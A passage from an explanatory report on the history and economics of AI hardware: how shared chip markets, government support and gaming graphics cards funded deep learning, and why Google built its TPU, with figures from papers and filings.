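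Buyers of less successful processes also helped pay for better chips. TSMC's revenue from its 10-nanometre process fell from NT$97 billion in 2018 to NT$23 billion in 2019, as the 7-nanometre process took over. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Q4* describes the older process as partly a way of learning to raise yields. Later in a process's life, cheaper products help to recover its cost. In 2018 TSMC was selling a version of its 28-nanometre process for mainstream phones, digital televisions and storage devices, and the 28-nanometre generation still earned TSMC NT$150 billion in 2019. Buyers of very different products thus share the cost of one generation, sometimes many years apart.

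AI processors also rely on advanced packaging, in which a manufacturer mounts several pieces of silicon side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring, so that they work almost as one chip. An early customer for TSMC's version, known as CoWoS, was Xilinx, whose programmable chips were used in communications equipment and to test other companies' chip designs. In 2011 Xilinx began shipping a programmable chip made of four slices joined this way, because a single piece of silicon that large would have had a poor yield. Nvidia used the technique in 2016 to place high-bandwidth memory next to a processor for data centres. Xilinx's large chips were expensive and sold in modest numbers, so its customers helped pay for making the technique work but added little to production volume.

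### When users and suppliers depend on each other

Better chips also created buyers. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described this process for what they called general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, keep improving, and prompt their users to invent things of their own. For example, a phone maker has more to gain from writing video software when processors get faster, and if people then buy phones for video, a chip maker has more to gain from designing a faster processor.

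Suppose the faster processor costs $1 billion to develop and earns its maker $10 a chip. If existing uses sell 80 million chips, the project would lose $200 million, so the chip maker drops it. If video adds another 40 million, the project makes $200 million and goes ahead. Other people can then use the processor too, including some who have no interest in video. But the phone maker whose software created the extra demand collects nothing from them, and ignores their gain when it decides how much to spend. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that companies acting separately would tend to innovate too little and too late. A large customer can help by committing itself in advance, much as NASA and the Air Force did for integrated circuits.

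Thompson and Spanuth argue that the cycle can also run backwards. Their concern is the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every computer. At the peak of Moore's law, CPU performance improved by 48 percent a year, so a specialised chip that was twice as fast lost its lead in about 21 months. From 2008 to 2013 the rate was only 8 percent, and the same lead would have lasted nine years. A specialised design therefore needs far fewer buyers than before to justify its cost:

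| Advantage over a CPU | Chips needed when CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed when CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | about 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 100 times as fast | about 83,000 | 15,000 |

As users whose calculations suit specialised chips switch to them, fewer are left to pay for better CPUs. CPUs then improve even more slowly, and more users leave. Those who cannot switch, such as people running databases, are stuck in what Thompson and Spanuth call a "slow lane". They calculated that if cost trends continued, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer some time between 2026 and 2032. They did not expect it to go that far, and thought manufacturers would instead have to slow the release of new processes dramatically within about ten years.

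AI developers did move to specialised chips, as the argument implies, but new processes have kept coming. TSMC began volume production with its 2-nanometre process on schedule in 2025, when its 3-nanometre process was in its fourth year. Thompson and Spanuth had cited a forecast that 5-nanometre chips would be in large-scale production by 2026. By 2025 the 5-nanometre process was already TSMC's largest source of wafer revenue, at 36 percent, and the 3-nanometre process provided another 24 percent, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026).

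One reason is that the market grew much faster than the 5 percent a year in Thompson and Spanuth's figures, and AI supplied much of the new demand. The other is that specialised chips each need their own design spending but can still be made in the same factory. TSMC describes its coming A14 process as optimised for phones, high-performance computing and AI. Thompson and Spanuth's model lets every processor use the latest process, so it doesn't imply that a move from CPUs to AI chips would by itself leave the factories without enough work. They may still be right to worry about CPU users, since a foundry can prosper without making faster CPUs. Their concern about concentration also has some support. GlobalFoundries, one of the four companies that still had leading-edge factories, had decided by the time they wrote not to develop the next process.

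### The part that taxpayers paid

Governments had helped to build the industry that phone makers bought their chips from. Taiwan's government set up a public pilot plant in the 1970s with help from the American company RCA, and bore the whole risk of the early research. It then passed the technology to private companies and founded TSMC in 1987. Goldberg and colleagues describe similar efforts in South Korea, where the state paid for the vast majority of semiconductor research through the 1980s, and in Japan, where a ministry controlled which companies could license foreign technology. In the United States, the government contributed $100 million a year to Sematech, a research consortium set up in the late 1980s, and member companies contributed $150 million.

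Nobody has a good total for this support, because it took so many forms, including cheap loans, tax breaks and protection from imports. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that it mattered most while each country's industry was young. That is consistent with governments helping companies to start making chips and ordinary customers then paying for most of the growth. If so, later sales to those customers resulted partly from government support, not from private demand alone.

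It is less clear that public money could have replaced the private buyers. The Defense Department's programme to develop its own chips produced working ones and shared the results among contractors. But weapons managers were reluctant to risk untried technology, and the new chips were expensive compared with older ones. By 1988, after nearly $1 billion of spending, the F-111D jet was the only system receiving circuit cards that used them.

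## How video games supplied the hardware for deep learning

Phones and personal computers helped pay for better factories, but the chips that changed AI research came from a narrower market, graphics cards for computer gamers. Between about 2004 and 2013, researchers found that these cards could train neural networks many times faster than a CPU could, at a price a university laboratory could afford. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, then became the main approach to AI.

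### Why games and neural networks need similar chips

A game represents each object as a mesh of triangles. When the player's view changes, the computer has to work out where every corner of every triangle now appears on the screen. It multiplies each corner's coordinates by a 4 × 4 matrix (a grid of numbers), which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. A scene with a million corners, redrawn 60 times a second, needs about 1.7 billion of these operations a second. The computer must also calculate the colour of each pixel, and a 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about two million pixels. Most of these calculations don't depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands at once.

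A neural network does much the same arithmetic as 3D graphics. In each layer, every artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, which are among the network's parameters, and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons needs a million multiplications, and nearly as many additions, for each example. During training, the computer applies the same weights to a whole batch of examples, much as it applies the same matrix to every corner in a scene when rendering graphics.

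Both tasks also need fast memory, because a chip that multiplies quickly is of little use if its memory supplies the numbers slowly. Games need it partly for texture mapping, which wraps stored images around surfaces. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024) lists this among the essential tasks of 3D graphics. Neural networks need it to fetch weights. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a gaming card that could read about 100 gigabytes a second, several times as much as a CPU of the time. At that speed, it could read 45 million parameters, which take up 180 megabytes at four bytes each, in about 1.8 milliseconds.

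That card, Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, had 240 processing cores, while the CPU in the same computer had two. A CPU uses much of its area to keep recently used data nearby and to handle programs that branch unpredictably. The GPU on a graphics card uses more of its transistors for arithmetic. Its cores also run at about half the clock speed of a CPU's, according to *A Retrospective Recount of Computer Architecture Research* (2019), and the power this saves lets designers add more cores and faster memory.

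A GPU reads memory at full speed only when its cores request neighbouring data in order, and data must be copied to the card before the GPU can use it. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the job took 20 milliseconds, most of it spent moving the numbers to and from the card. They reduced this delay by keeping all the network's parameters on the card during training and sending the examples in large batches.

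### From arcade machines to programmable cards

Arcade machines used special video hardware from the 1970s because memory was expensive, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). A mass market for 3D graphics followed in the 1990s. *Computational Physics on Graphics Processing Units* (2012) names the 1993 shooting game DOOM as a landmark and attributes the power of later GPUs to the games industry's constant need for more realistic pictures. Graphics cards began to speed up 3D games in the mid-1990s, and in 1999 Nvidia introduced what it called the first GPU.

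Gamers replaced their cards often, because new games ran badly on old ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, joked in a keynote (Nvidia, 2026) that his future customers' parents had paid "year after year after year". Nvidia released a new top model every year or two. The GTX 280 of 2008 came with 1 gigabyte of memory. Researchers got more without having to ask for it, later using versions of the GTX 580 (2010) with 3 gigabytes and the GTX 680 (2012) with 4.

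The first GPUs could carry out only a fixed series of drawing steps. Around 2001, Nvidia introduced a programmable shader, which let game developers write short programs to calculate the colour of each pixel, so they could improve lighting and surfaces. A chip that can run a custom program on millions of pixels can also run one on numbers unrelated to pictures.

Until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a graphics chip (GPU) for other calculations had to translate them into graphical operations, as Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) explain in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. For a neural network, that meant storing the weights and inputs as if they were images, "drawing" their products and reading the answer from the finished picture. Oh and Jung ran a neural network on a GPU in 2004. In 2006 Chellapilla, Puri and Simard used one to process documents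 with a convolutional network, which slides small sets of weights across an image to look for the same pattern everywhere. The programs were hard to write and debug, and Cireşan and colleagues describe the early speed gains as relatively modest.

Better programming tools came partly from universities. As a doctoral student at Stanford, Ian Buck led development of Brook, an extension of the C programming language that let people use a GPU without describing their problem as graphics. According to *Machine Learning in Python* (2020), Buck was trying small neural networks on GPUs in 2005. The next year he joined Nvidia, where he created CUDA (Compute Unified Device Architecture), a system for writing general programs for Nvidia's chips in a language much like C. Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006 and released it in 2007.

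### Who paid for CUDA

Nvidia included CUDA in GeForce, its range for gamers, rather than limiting it to expensive cards for engineers and scientists, so that programmers would have many machines to write for. Few gamers had any use for it. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang recalls that including CUDA raised the company's costs by 50 percent when its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) was 35 percent. Gamers would not pay extra, so the company had to absorb the cost.

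Taken literally, those figures would have left Nvidia with almost no gross profit. A card that sells for $100 at a 35 percent margin costs $65 to make. If that cost rises by half, it becomes $97.50, which leaves $2.50. But Nvidia's accounts show much higher margins after CUDA's release. Its *Q310 Form 10Q* (2009) reports a gross profit of $1.03 billion on revenue of $2.94 billion for the nine months to late October 2008, a margin of 35 percent. In the same months of 2009, the margin was 31 percent. Huang may have been remembering the margin after the increase, or the 50 percent increase may have applied to only some cards.

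Huang also recalls that the company's market value fell from about $7 billion to $1.5 billion and stayed low "for a while". Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010) puts the value of shares held by outside investors at $6.7 billion in July 2009, so a fall that deep cannot have lasted long. The 2008 financial crisis lowered most companies' share prices anyway. His recollections are good evidence that CUDA was expensive, but not of exactly how much it cost.

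Gamers paid for the basic chip and bought it in large enough numbers to make it cheap, but they did not choose to pay for the features that made it easy to use for AI. If Huang's account is right, Nvidia's shareholders paid for those features through lower profits, in the hope of later sales to scientists and engineers. Without the gaming business, however, Nvidia would have had no cheap product to put CUDA in, and far fewer people would have had a card that could run it. Huang says researchers discovered CUDA on GeForce partly because many of them were gamers who built their own computers. By early 2010, more than 300 universities were teaching parallel programming with CUDA, according to Nvidia's annual filing.

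Nvidia was not yet designing its chips for neural networks. Its filing for that year lists the kinds of program that its new chip design, Fermi, should speed up. The list includes physics simulation, ray tracing (a way of calculating light), sorting and search, but not machine learning. Gaming remained Nvidia's largest business through its 2022 fiscal year, and data centres overtook it the year after.

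### Neural networks on gaming cards

Raina and colleagues compared the GTX 280 with a dual-core CPU running well-optimised code. On each, they trained one layer of a deep belief network, a type of neural network that finds patterns in unlabelled data. The table shows how long each took to process a million examples.

| Parameters | Dual-core CPU | Gaming card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 times |
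| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 times |

The card's advantage was greatest for large networks, partly because large matrices provided enough work for all 240 cores. Much of the increase came about because the CPU slowed down. Its time per parameter more than tripled between the smallest and largest networks, while the card's fell by about 40 percent. Slow access to main memory may explain the CPU's slowdown. If so, the often-quoted "70 times" speedup reflects the card's faster memory as well as its faster arithmetic.

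The researchers then turned to a four-layer network with nearly 100 million parameters, at a time when published deep belief networks typically had between 1 million and 4 million. They cut its training time from several weeks to about a day. Its lower layers connected each neuron to only a small patch of the image, so the calculation involved many small matrices, and the graphics card was only about 10 times faster than the CPU on networks of this kind.

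Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of card to test whether neural networks needed better methods or just more computing power. Most researchers thought that plain networks with many layers trained badly, and had developed complicated workarounds. The Swiss team instead used backpropagation, a method from the 1970s and 1980s that works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. They trained the network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test, and kept generating slightly distorted copies of the images so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

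Cireşan and colleagues' best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the previous record. A difference of four digits is too small to show that the plain network was better, but it at least matched much more elaborate methods. Training took 114.5 hours on the card, which ran the main calculations 40 times faster than the CPU. The CPU would have needed more than six months. They concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

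They also noted that CPU cores had become at least 20 times faster since researchers first tried such networks on MNIST more than a decade earlier. Switching to a gaming card gave a further 40-fold speedup almost at once, for a combined gain of about 800-fold.

The next year a group of convolutional networks running on GPUs won a contest to recognise traffic signs. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history of the field, calls it the first system to beat human performance at visual recognition in a controlled competition. But traffic signs and digits are simple images in a small number of categories, so many researchers could still doubt that the method would work on ordinary photographs.

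### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs, and its annual contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The 2012 winner was a convolutional network trained by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto. The correct answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images in five to six days, using two GTX 580 gaming cards. The cards sold for about $500 each at launch.

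The training compute can be estimated from the size of the network. A forward pass on one image took about 1.4 billion FLOP, and a training step on that image took three times as much. The team went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, for a total of roughly 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP. At their full rated speed, two cards could have completed about three times as many FLOP in the same period. If a CPU was 40 times slower than one card, as in the Swiss experiment, training on a single CPU would have taken about 440 days.

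The network was also too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so the team put half the neurons on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. In a test on an earlier version of the contest, the two-card network's error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. AlexNet won the later contest by almost 11 points, so the smaller version would probably have won too. The Toronto team wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

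Other changes mattered too. A simpler formula for a neuron's output let a small test network reach the same error six times faster, and a technique called dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, helped the network handle new images. ImageNet supplied far more labelled examples than researchers had a few years earlier. A gaming card from 2012 would have been much less useful in 1995, when nobody had a photograph collection of that size. Faster hardware in turn made a large dataset worth having, since a CPU would have taken far too long to process it.

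Games also helped to bring better memory to market. The memory maker SK Hynix and the chip designer AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics, developed high-bandwidth memory, which connects to the processor through thousands of short wires. It first appeared in 2015 in an AMD gaming card, the Radeon R9 Fury X, which could read 512 gigabytes a second, about 3.6 times as much as the GTX 280. Most later gaming cards went back to cheaper memory, so gamers gave the technology an early market but not lasting volume. Its most important use came to be in AI processors, which have to fetch billions of weights.

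### A thousand machines or three

A company with enough computers could train a very large network without gaming cards. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion parameters on 1,000 of Google's machines, which had 16,000 CPU cores in total. They used unlabeled images from 10 million YouTube videos. After three days of training, one neuron responded strongly to human faces, and others to cats and human bodies.

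Andrew Ng had worked on both the Google network and the earlier Stanford experiments with the GTX 280. He and his colleagues then set out to repeat the result with gaming cards. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes their system, in which each machine had four GTX 680 cards. COTS HPC stands for "commodity off-the-shelf high performance computing".

| | Google | Stanford, smaller network | Stanford, larger network |
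|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Main processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 gaming cards | 64 gaming cards |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | about 2 days | about 3 days |
| Accuracy of best face-detecting neuron | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

The two teams used slightly different networks and test images, so the accuracies are only roughly comparable. Always answering "no face" would have scored about 65 percent on either test. The larger Stanford network did slightly worse than the smaller one, and Coates and colleagues admitted they had not found a good use for the extra parameters.

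Google's equipment cost around $1 million and Stanford's around $20,000, according to Wired figures quoted in The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013). The Register's article appears to apply the lower figure to the 16-machine system, but that cannot be right. A GTX 680 cost more than $400, according to SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb*, so the 64 cards in that system alone would have cost over $25,000. The 12 cards in the three-machine system would have cost about $5,000, which makes $20,000 plausible for that version. If so, gaming cards made the experiment about 50 times cheaper.

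The gaming cards accounted for only part of that saving, and tools from scientific computing also contributed. At the highest speed-up that Raina and colleagues measured, 12 GTX 280s would have matched about 1,700 CPU cores, roughly a tenth of what Google used. The GTX 680 was faster, but not ten times faster. Much of the remaining difference probably came from faster communication between machines. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying 250 million parameters between machines over an ordinary office network would take at least 8 seconds, while a card could process an image in milliseconds. So they connected their machines with InfiniBand, a much faster kind of network common in supercomputers. They also based their fastest code on matrix routines from MAGMA, a free library for scientific computing.

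### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) says a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning, which lost for decades before it won. Researchers had worked out backpropagation by the 1970s and combined it with convolutional networks by 1989, but most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until the 2010s.

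Hooker attributes much of the delay to CPUs. They were good at following complicated instructions but had to move data to and from memory through a narrow connection, which made them poorly suited to multiplying large matrices. Researchers in the 1980s already knew that neural networks needed many calculations at once. The programming languages that dominated AI, LISP and Prolog, suited systems based on logical rules. In Hooker's account, the right hardware arrived through a "fluke", when researchers found a new use for chips built for games.

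The Swiss experiment supports this argument well, because it matched the record by adding computing power to an old method that most researchers had given up on. Other evidence is less clear. Hooker compares Google's 16,000 CPU cores with "two CPU cores and four GPUs", but Coates and colleagues needed three machines, each with eight CPU cores and four GPUs. This correction barely weakens the point. Hooker acknowledges a more serious difficulty, which is that nobody can rerun history to see how an idea would have done on different hardware. Large labelled datasets, better formulas for neurons and faster chips all arrived within a few years of one another.

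The lottery also affects what researchers work on next. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a design meant to capture how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs, so they cost more to develop. Cheap gaming chips lowered the cost of methods based on large matrix multiplications, which gave researchers a reason to favour those methods even where another might have worked as well.

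### Deep learning without games

If nobody had played video games on computers, AI researchers would have had to use CPUs, find another customer for parallel chips, or pay for such chips themselves.

At their peak rate of improvement, 48 percent a year, CPUs would have taken a little over nine years to close a 40-fold gap with gaming cards. At the 8 percent a year that Thompson and Spanuth found for 2008 to 2013, closing it would have taken almost 50 years. Manufacturers were also putting more cores on each CPU, which might have shortened the wait, but researchers still could not have counted on ordinary CPU progress to replace the gaming card within a few years.

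AlexNet could have been trained on CPUs instead. If each of its two gaming cards did the work of 40 CPUs, it would have needed about 80. At an assumed $1,000 per computer, those would have cost $80,000, compared with about $1,000 for the two cards. The real cost would have been higher, because computers in a cluster spend time waiting for one another, but Google's network shows that the approach could work. A large company or a well-funded laboratory could therefore have trained something like AlexNet in 2012 without gaming cards. A small university group would have found it much harder, especially if it had to try out dozens of designs first.

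Several groups also built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but Hooker writes that these projects had too few users to pay for repeated redesigns. The Connection Machine, a highly parallel computer from 1985, relied on funding from the American military research agency DARPA, and its maker went bankrupt after the funding ended. The bankruptcy is only partly evidence of weak demand, since Hooker also notes that most parallel machines of the time suited logic programming better than neural networks. A machine better suited to neural networks might have been more successful, but it would still have had to compete with CPUs, which were improving quickly at little cost to researchers.

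By about 2010, scientists offered a larger market, using GPUs for tasks such as simulating molecules and searching for oil. Nvidia (2011) told its shareholders that China's Tianhe-1A, then the world's fastest supercomputer, contained more than 7,000 of its Tesla processors for scientific computing. A year later, Nvidia reported that 35 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used its GPUs, three times as many as the year before. These customers gave Nvidia a reason to add features that gamers did not need, some of which also helped AI.

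Scientists alone probably could not have supported the chips at anything like the same price. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new generation of chip at $30 million to $80 million. Before manufacturing costs, that is between $4,300 and $11,400 per chip if spread over 7,000 processors, but between $3 and $8 if spread over 10 million gaming cards. In its 2010 filing, Nvidia described the same advantage, saying it combined its designs with "mass market economies-of-scale". A government laboratory might have paid the higher price for a supercomputer, and AI researchers could then have asked for time on it, but they could not have bought two of its chips for a desktop computer and run them for a week.

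Film studios and engineers also needed to draw 3D scenes, so they might have created a market for graphics cards too. But they bought far fewer cards than gamers did, and they would have had to pay much more for each.

On this evidence, video games made deep learning arrive earlier and cost much less, but it would have been possible without them. They cut the cost of experiments like Google's by a factor of perhaps 50. It is much harder to estimate how many years they saved, because that depends on how soon a rich company would have paid for CPUs or a chip of its own. Google had the computers in 2012 and was already using them for neural networks, which suggests that without games the delay would have been years rather than decades. Games probably had a larger effect on who did the research. Small academic teams in Switzerland and Toronto made the breakthroughs of 2010 and 2012 using graphics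 cards that a student could buy in a shop.

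## How speech recognition, translation and recommendation led to AI chips

Researchers trained neural networks on cheap chips developed for video games. The next large source of demand was running trained networks for the public. Google and later Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wanted to recognise speech, translate text or recommend videos for hundreds of millions of people, and ordinary servers could not do this cheaply enough. Google therefore designed its own accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks, and has since trained some of its most capable models on later versions.

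### Speech recognition begins to work

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short slices, typically a hundred a second, and estimates which speech sound each slice contains. For decades, engineers made that estimate with statistical models of each sound. Between about 2009 and 2012, researchers at universities and technology companies began using deep neural networks instead. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that this reduced wrongly recognised words by 30 percent, the biggest gain in 20 years. A system that had misheard 20 words in a hundred would now mishear 14.

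Cheaper computing had made this possible. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with a 32-processor computer. He recalls in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that the networks needed about a million times more compute before they worked on real problems, and he credits Moore's law with providing enough by about 2008 to 2010. Faster chips can explain only part of that increase, because even at their peak rate of improvement, 48 percent a year, CPUs would have become about 1,700 times faster in 19 years. If Dean's figure is roughly right, much of the rest must have come from using many more processors at once.

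A company can train a speech network once and use it for everyone, but it has to run the network again for every slice of every recording. The cost of inference therefore grows with the number of users and can become very large for a popular service.

### Three minutes a day

According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google's engineers estimated in 2013 that if people used voice search with neural speech recognition for three minutes a day, the company's data centres would have to double, which would be very expensive with CPUs.

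The paper does not give the number of people the engineers had in mind, and neither does Jouppi (2017), in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*. Gartenberg (2024), in *TPU transformation*, quotes Dean as saying "hundreds of millions of people". The accounts also differ on what would have doubled, as Jouppi mentions the number of data centres and Dean mentions the number of computers in them.

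If 300 million people each talked for three minutes a day, Google would have to process 900 million minutes of speech a day, equivalent to 625,000 people talking at any moment on average. With 900 million people, the average would be nearly 1.9 million. None of the accounts gives the size of the speech network or of Google's existing fleet, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The three minutes of daily use was also an assumption, not a forecast. But even if the estimate was two or three times too high or too low, the engineers might have made the same decision, because the extra work would still have been far too much for the company's idle servers.

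### Why Google had said no before

Google had discussed special chips as early as 2006 but decided against them, because the few programs that could use them could run almost for free on spare server capacity. A company needs enough servers for its busiest hours, so at other times it can run extra programs without buying new machines. Jouppi and colleagues cite earlier research that found servers fully busy less than 10 percent of the time.

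Better software could also make a slow program practical on ordinary computers. Around 2007, Google's translation researchers won a government contest with a system that took 12 hours to translate a sentence. It used counts of how often each five-word sequence appeared in a collection of two trillion words, and it read its disks about 100,000 times for each word it translated. Dean recalls spending two or three months helping the team fit the counts into the memory of 200 machines, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second. The program mostly looked up stored numbers, so a chip full of multipliers would not have made it much faster.

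Neural speech recognition required so much multiplication for so many users that Google could no longer rely on spare capacity, which was free. A special chip would now save money if it cost less than a second fleet of servers. Having so many users also let Google spread the design cost over more chips. Andy Swing, a Google hardware engineer, told Gartenberg that the team expected to build fewer than 10,000 chips and ended up building more than 100,000.

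Google could use tens of thousands of chips itself. The special chips of the 1990s had never had so many users. From 1995, for example, researchers deployed just 25 workstations with a custom chip called T0 for speech recognition. The chip ran neural networks 25 times faster than a standard workstation of the time and trained them 20 times faster.

### The first TPU

The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) project began in late 2013. Google designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. The chip was for inference only, and Google bought ordinary GPUs for training. The engineers had first tried field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture, but these were slower than GPUs.

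The TPU's main part is a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell multiplies two 8-bit whole numbers and adds the result to a running total. The grid therefore has 65,536 multipliers, and it runs at 700 million cycles a second. Counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, the chip can do

65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

An 8-bit number can have only 256 values, while most neural networks of the time used 32-bit decimals. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that multiplying 8-bit whole numbers takes a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit decimals, and that adding them takes a thirteenth of the energy and a thirty-eighth of the area. Dean says the team was not sure networks would still work with such rough numbers, but it had some early evidence that they might and built the whole chip around 8-bit arithmetic.

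Fetching numbers from memory uses much more energy than the arithmetic itself, so the TPU saves energy by using each input it fetches up to 256 times. Each cell in the chip holds one of the network's weights, while the inputs enter from the left and move from cell to cell. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the result to a total from a neighbouring cell, and passes the input and the new total on. According to Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, this cuts the energy used for overheads in each calculation by more than a factor of ten. Computer scientists had proposed such "systolic" designs in the 1970s, but mainstream chip designers had largely forgotten them.

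The TPU also left out most of the circuits that help a CPU run many kinds of program. Control circuits took up just 2 percent of its area. To save time, the engineers put the chip on a card that fitted into existing servers in place of a disk drive, and used ordinary memory that could deliver only 34 gigabytes a second. They also omitted many energy-saving features, so a TPU running at a tenth of its full workload used 88 percent of its full power.

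### What the chip achieved

Google compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both in its data centres in 2015. The TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as one of the two processors on a K80 card, with each network weighted by how much Google used it. The table shows the results for two networks of each type.

| Type of network | Share of TPU workload, July 2016 | TPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to GPU |
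|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 61% | 41 and 18.5 times | 16.7 and 60 times |
| Recurrent | 29% | 3.5 and 1.2 times | 8 and 1 times |
| Convolutional | 5% | 40.3 and 71 times | 25.4 and 26.3 times |

In a fully connected network, each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) attributes that 61 percent share to recommendation models, which Google used for advertising, search ranking, YouTube and its app store. Speech recognition had prompted the project, but within about a year of deployment, ranking and recommendation made up most of the workload.

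Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, gained the least. One of the two tested was part of Google's translation system. The TPU had to use each byte of weights about 1,350 times to keep all its multipliers busy, but these networks used each byte only 64 to 96 times, so they ran at 3 or 4 percent of the chip's peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the graphics memory used in the K80 would have roughly tripled the TPU's average speed.

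Google's services also needed to answer quickly, because people use slow services less. Developers of one network wanted 99 percent of its answers within 7 milliseconds. A GPU works best on large batches of requests, but filling a batch takes time. Within the time limit, the GPU reached only 37 percent of its top speed on this network, while the TPU reached 80 percent of its own.

The paper's best-known claim is that the TPU did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the CPU and GPU it was compared with. That range leaves out the power used by the server containing the chip. With the server included, the advantage was 14 to 16 times over the GPU and 17 to 34 times over the CPU. The CPU also ran the networks with floating-point numbers. Google had adapted one network to use 8-bit numbers on the CPU, which made it run about 3.5 times faster. If the other networks had gained as much,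 the TPU's advantage over the CPU, without the server, would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. That is still a large advantage, but part of the original figure came from simpler arithmetic that other chips could also use.

Nvidia objected to the choice of GPU. In *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, Ian Buck, the creator of CUDA, told The Next Platform that Nvidia had designed the K80's generation in 2009 for scientific computing, before anyone had tried deep learning on GPUs. Buck's own experiments in 2005 show that the last point is wrong, but the K80's design was old. By 2016 Nvidia was selling the P40, which it said could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

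Nvidia also published a comparison in which the P40 produced twice as many answers a second as the TPU (560,000 to 280,000, according to The Next Platform). The comparison means little because the two chips ran different networks. Google had measured the TPU on a simple five-layer network, while Nvidia tested the P40 on GoogLeNet, an image network, and answers per second varied 75-fold even among Google's own networks. Even if the P40 was twice as fast, it could draw more than three times as much power, 250 watts to the TPU's 75.

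Google's comparison fairly explained its decision, because the P40 did not exist when Google deployed the TPU, but it was a poor guide to how far ahead custom chips would stay. Nvidia added 8-bit arithmetic to its GPUs within about a year of the TPU's deployment, so the TPU probably brought cheaper inference forward by a few years at most.

### Translation on three kinds of chip

Google's translation service used a phrase-based system, which pieced together translations of short sequences of words. Neural translation was too slow to replace it, and usually less accurate when researchers trained both on very large collections of text. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network that made 60 percent fewer errors on average than the phrase-based system when human judges compared the two on simple, isolated sentences.

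The researchers timed the network as it translated 6,003 sentences from English to French on one server with two CPUs, first using only the CPUs, then adding a K80 GPU or a TPU. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one by a human.

| Processor | Total time | Time per sentence | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 1,322 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 31.20 |
| GPU | 3,028 seconds | 0.50 seconds | 31.20 |
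| TPU | 384 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 31.21 |

The GPU was less than half as fast as the CPUs because it spent so much time waiting. The network writes a translation one piece of a word at a time and typically keeps 8 to 12 unfinished versions, dropping the less promising ones. At every step, the program had to move data between the GPU and the rest of the server. Raina and colleagues had met the same problem in 2009. The two CPUs also had more than two-thirds of the GPU's peak speed, so the GPU would lose its lead if it spent much of its time waiting. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their program did not make full use of the GPU.

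The TPU's 8-bit arithmetic barely affected quality. To convert the weights, the researchers took each row of a weight matrix, found the largest weight ignoring its sign, and calculated

8-bit weight = round(127 × weight / largest weight in the row)

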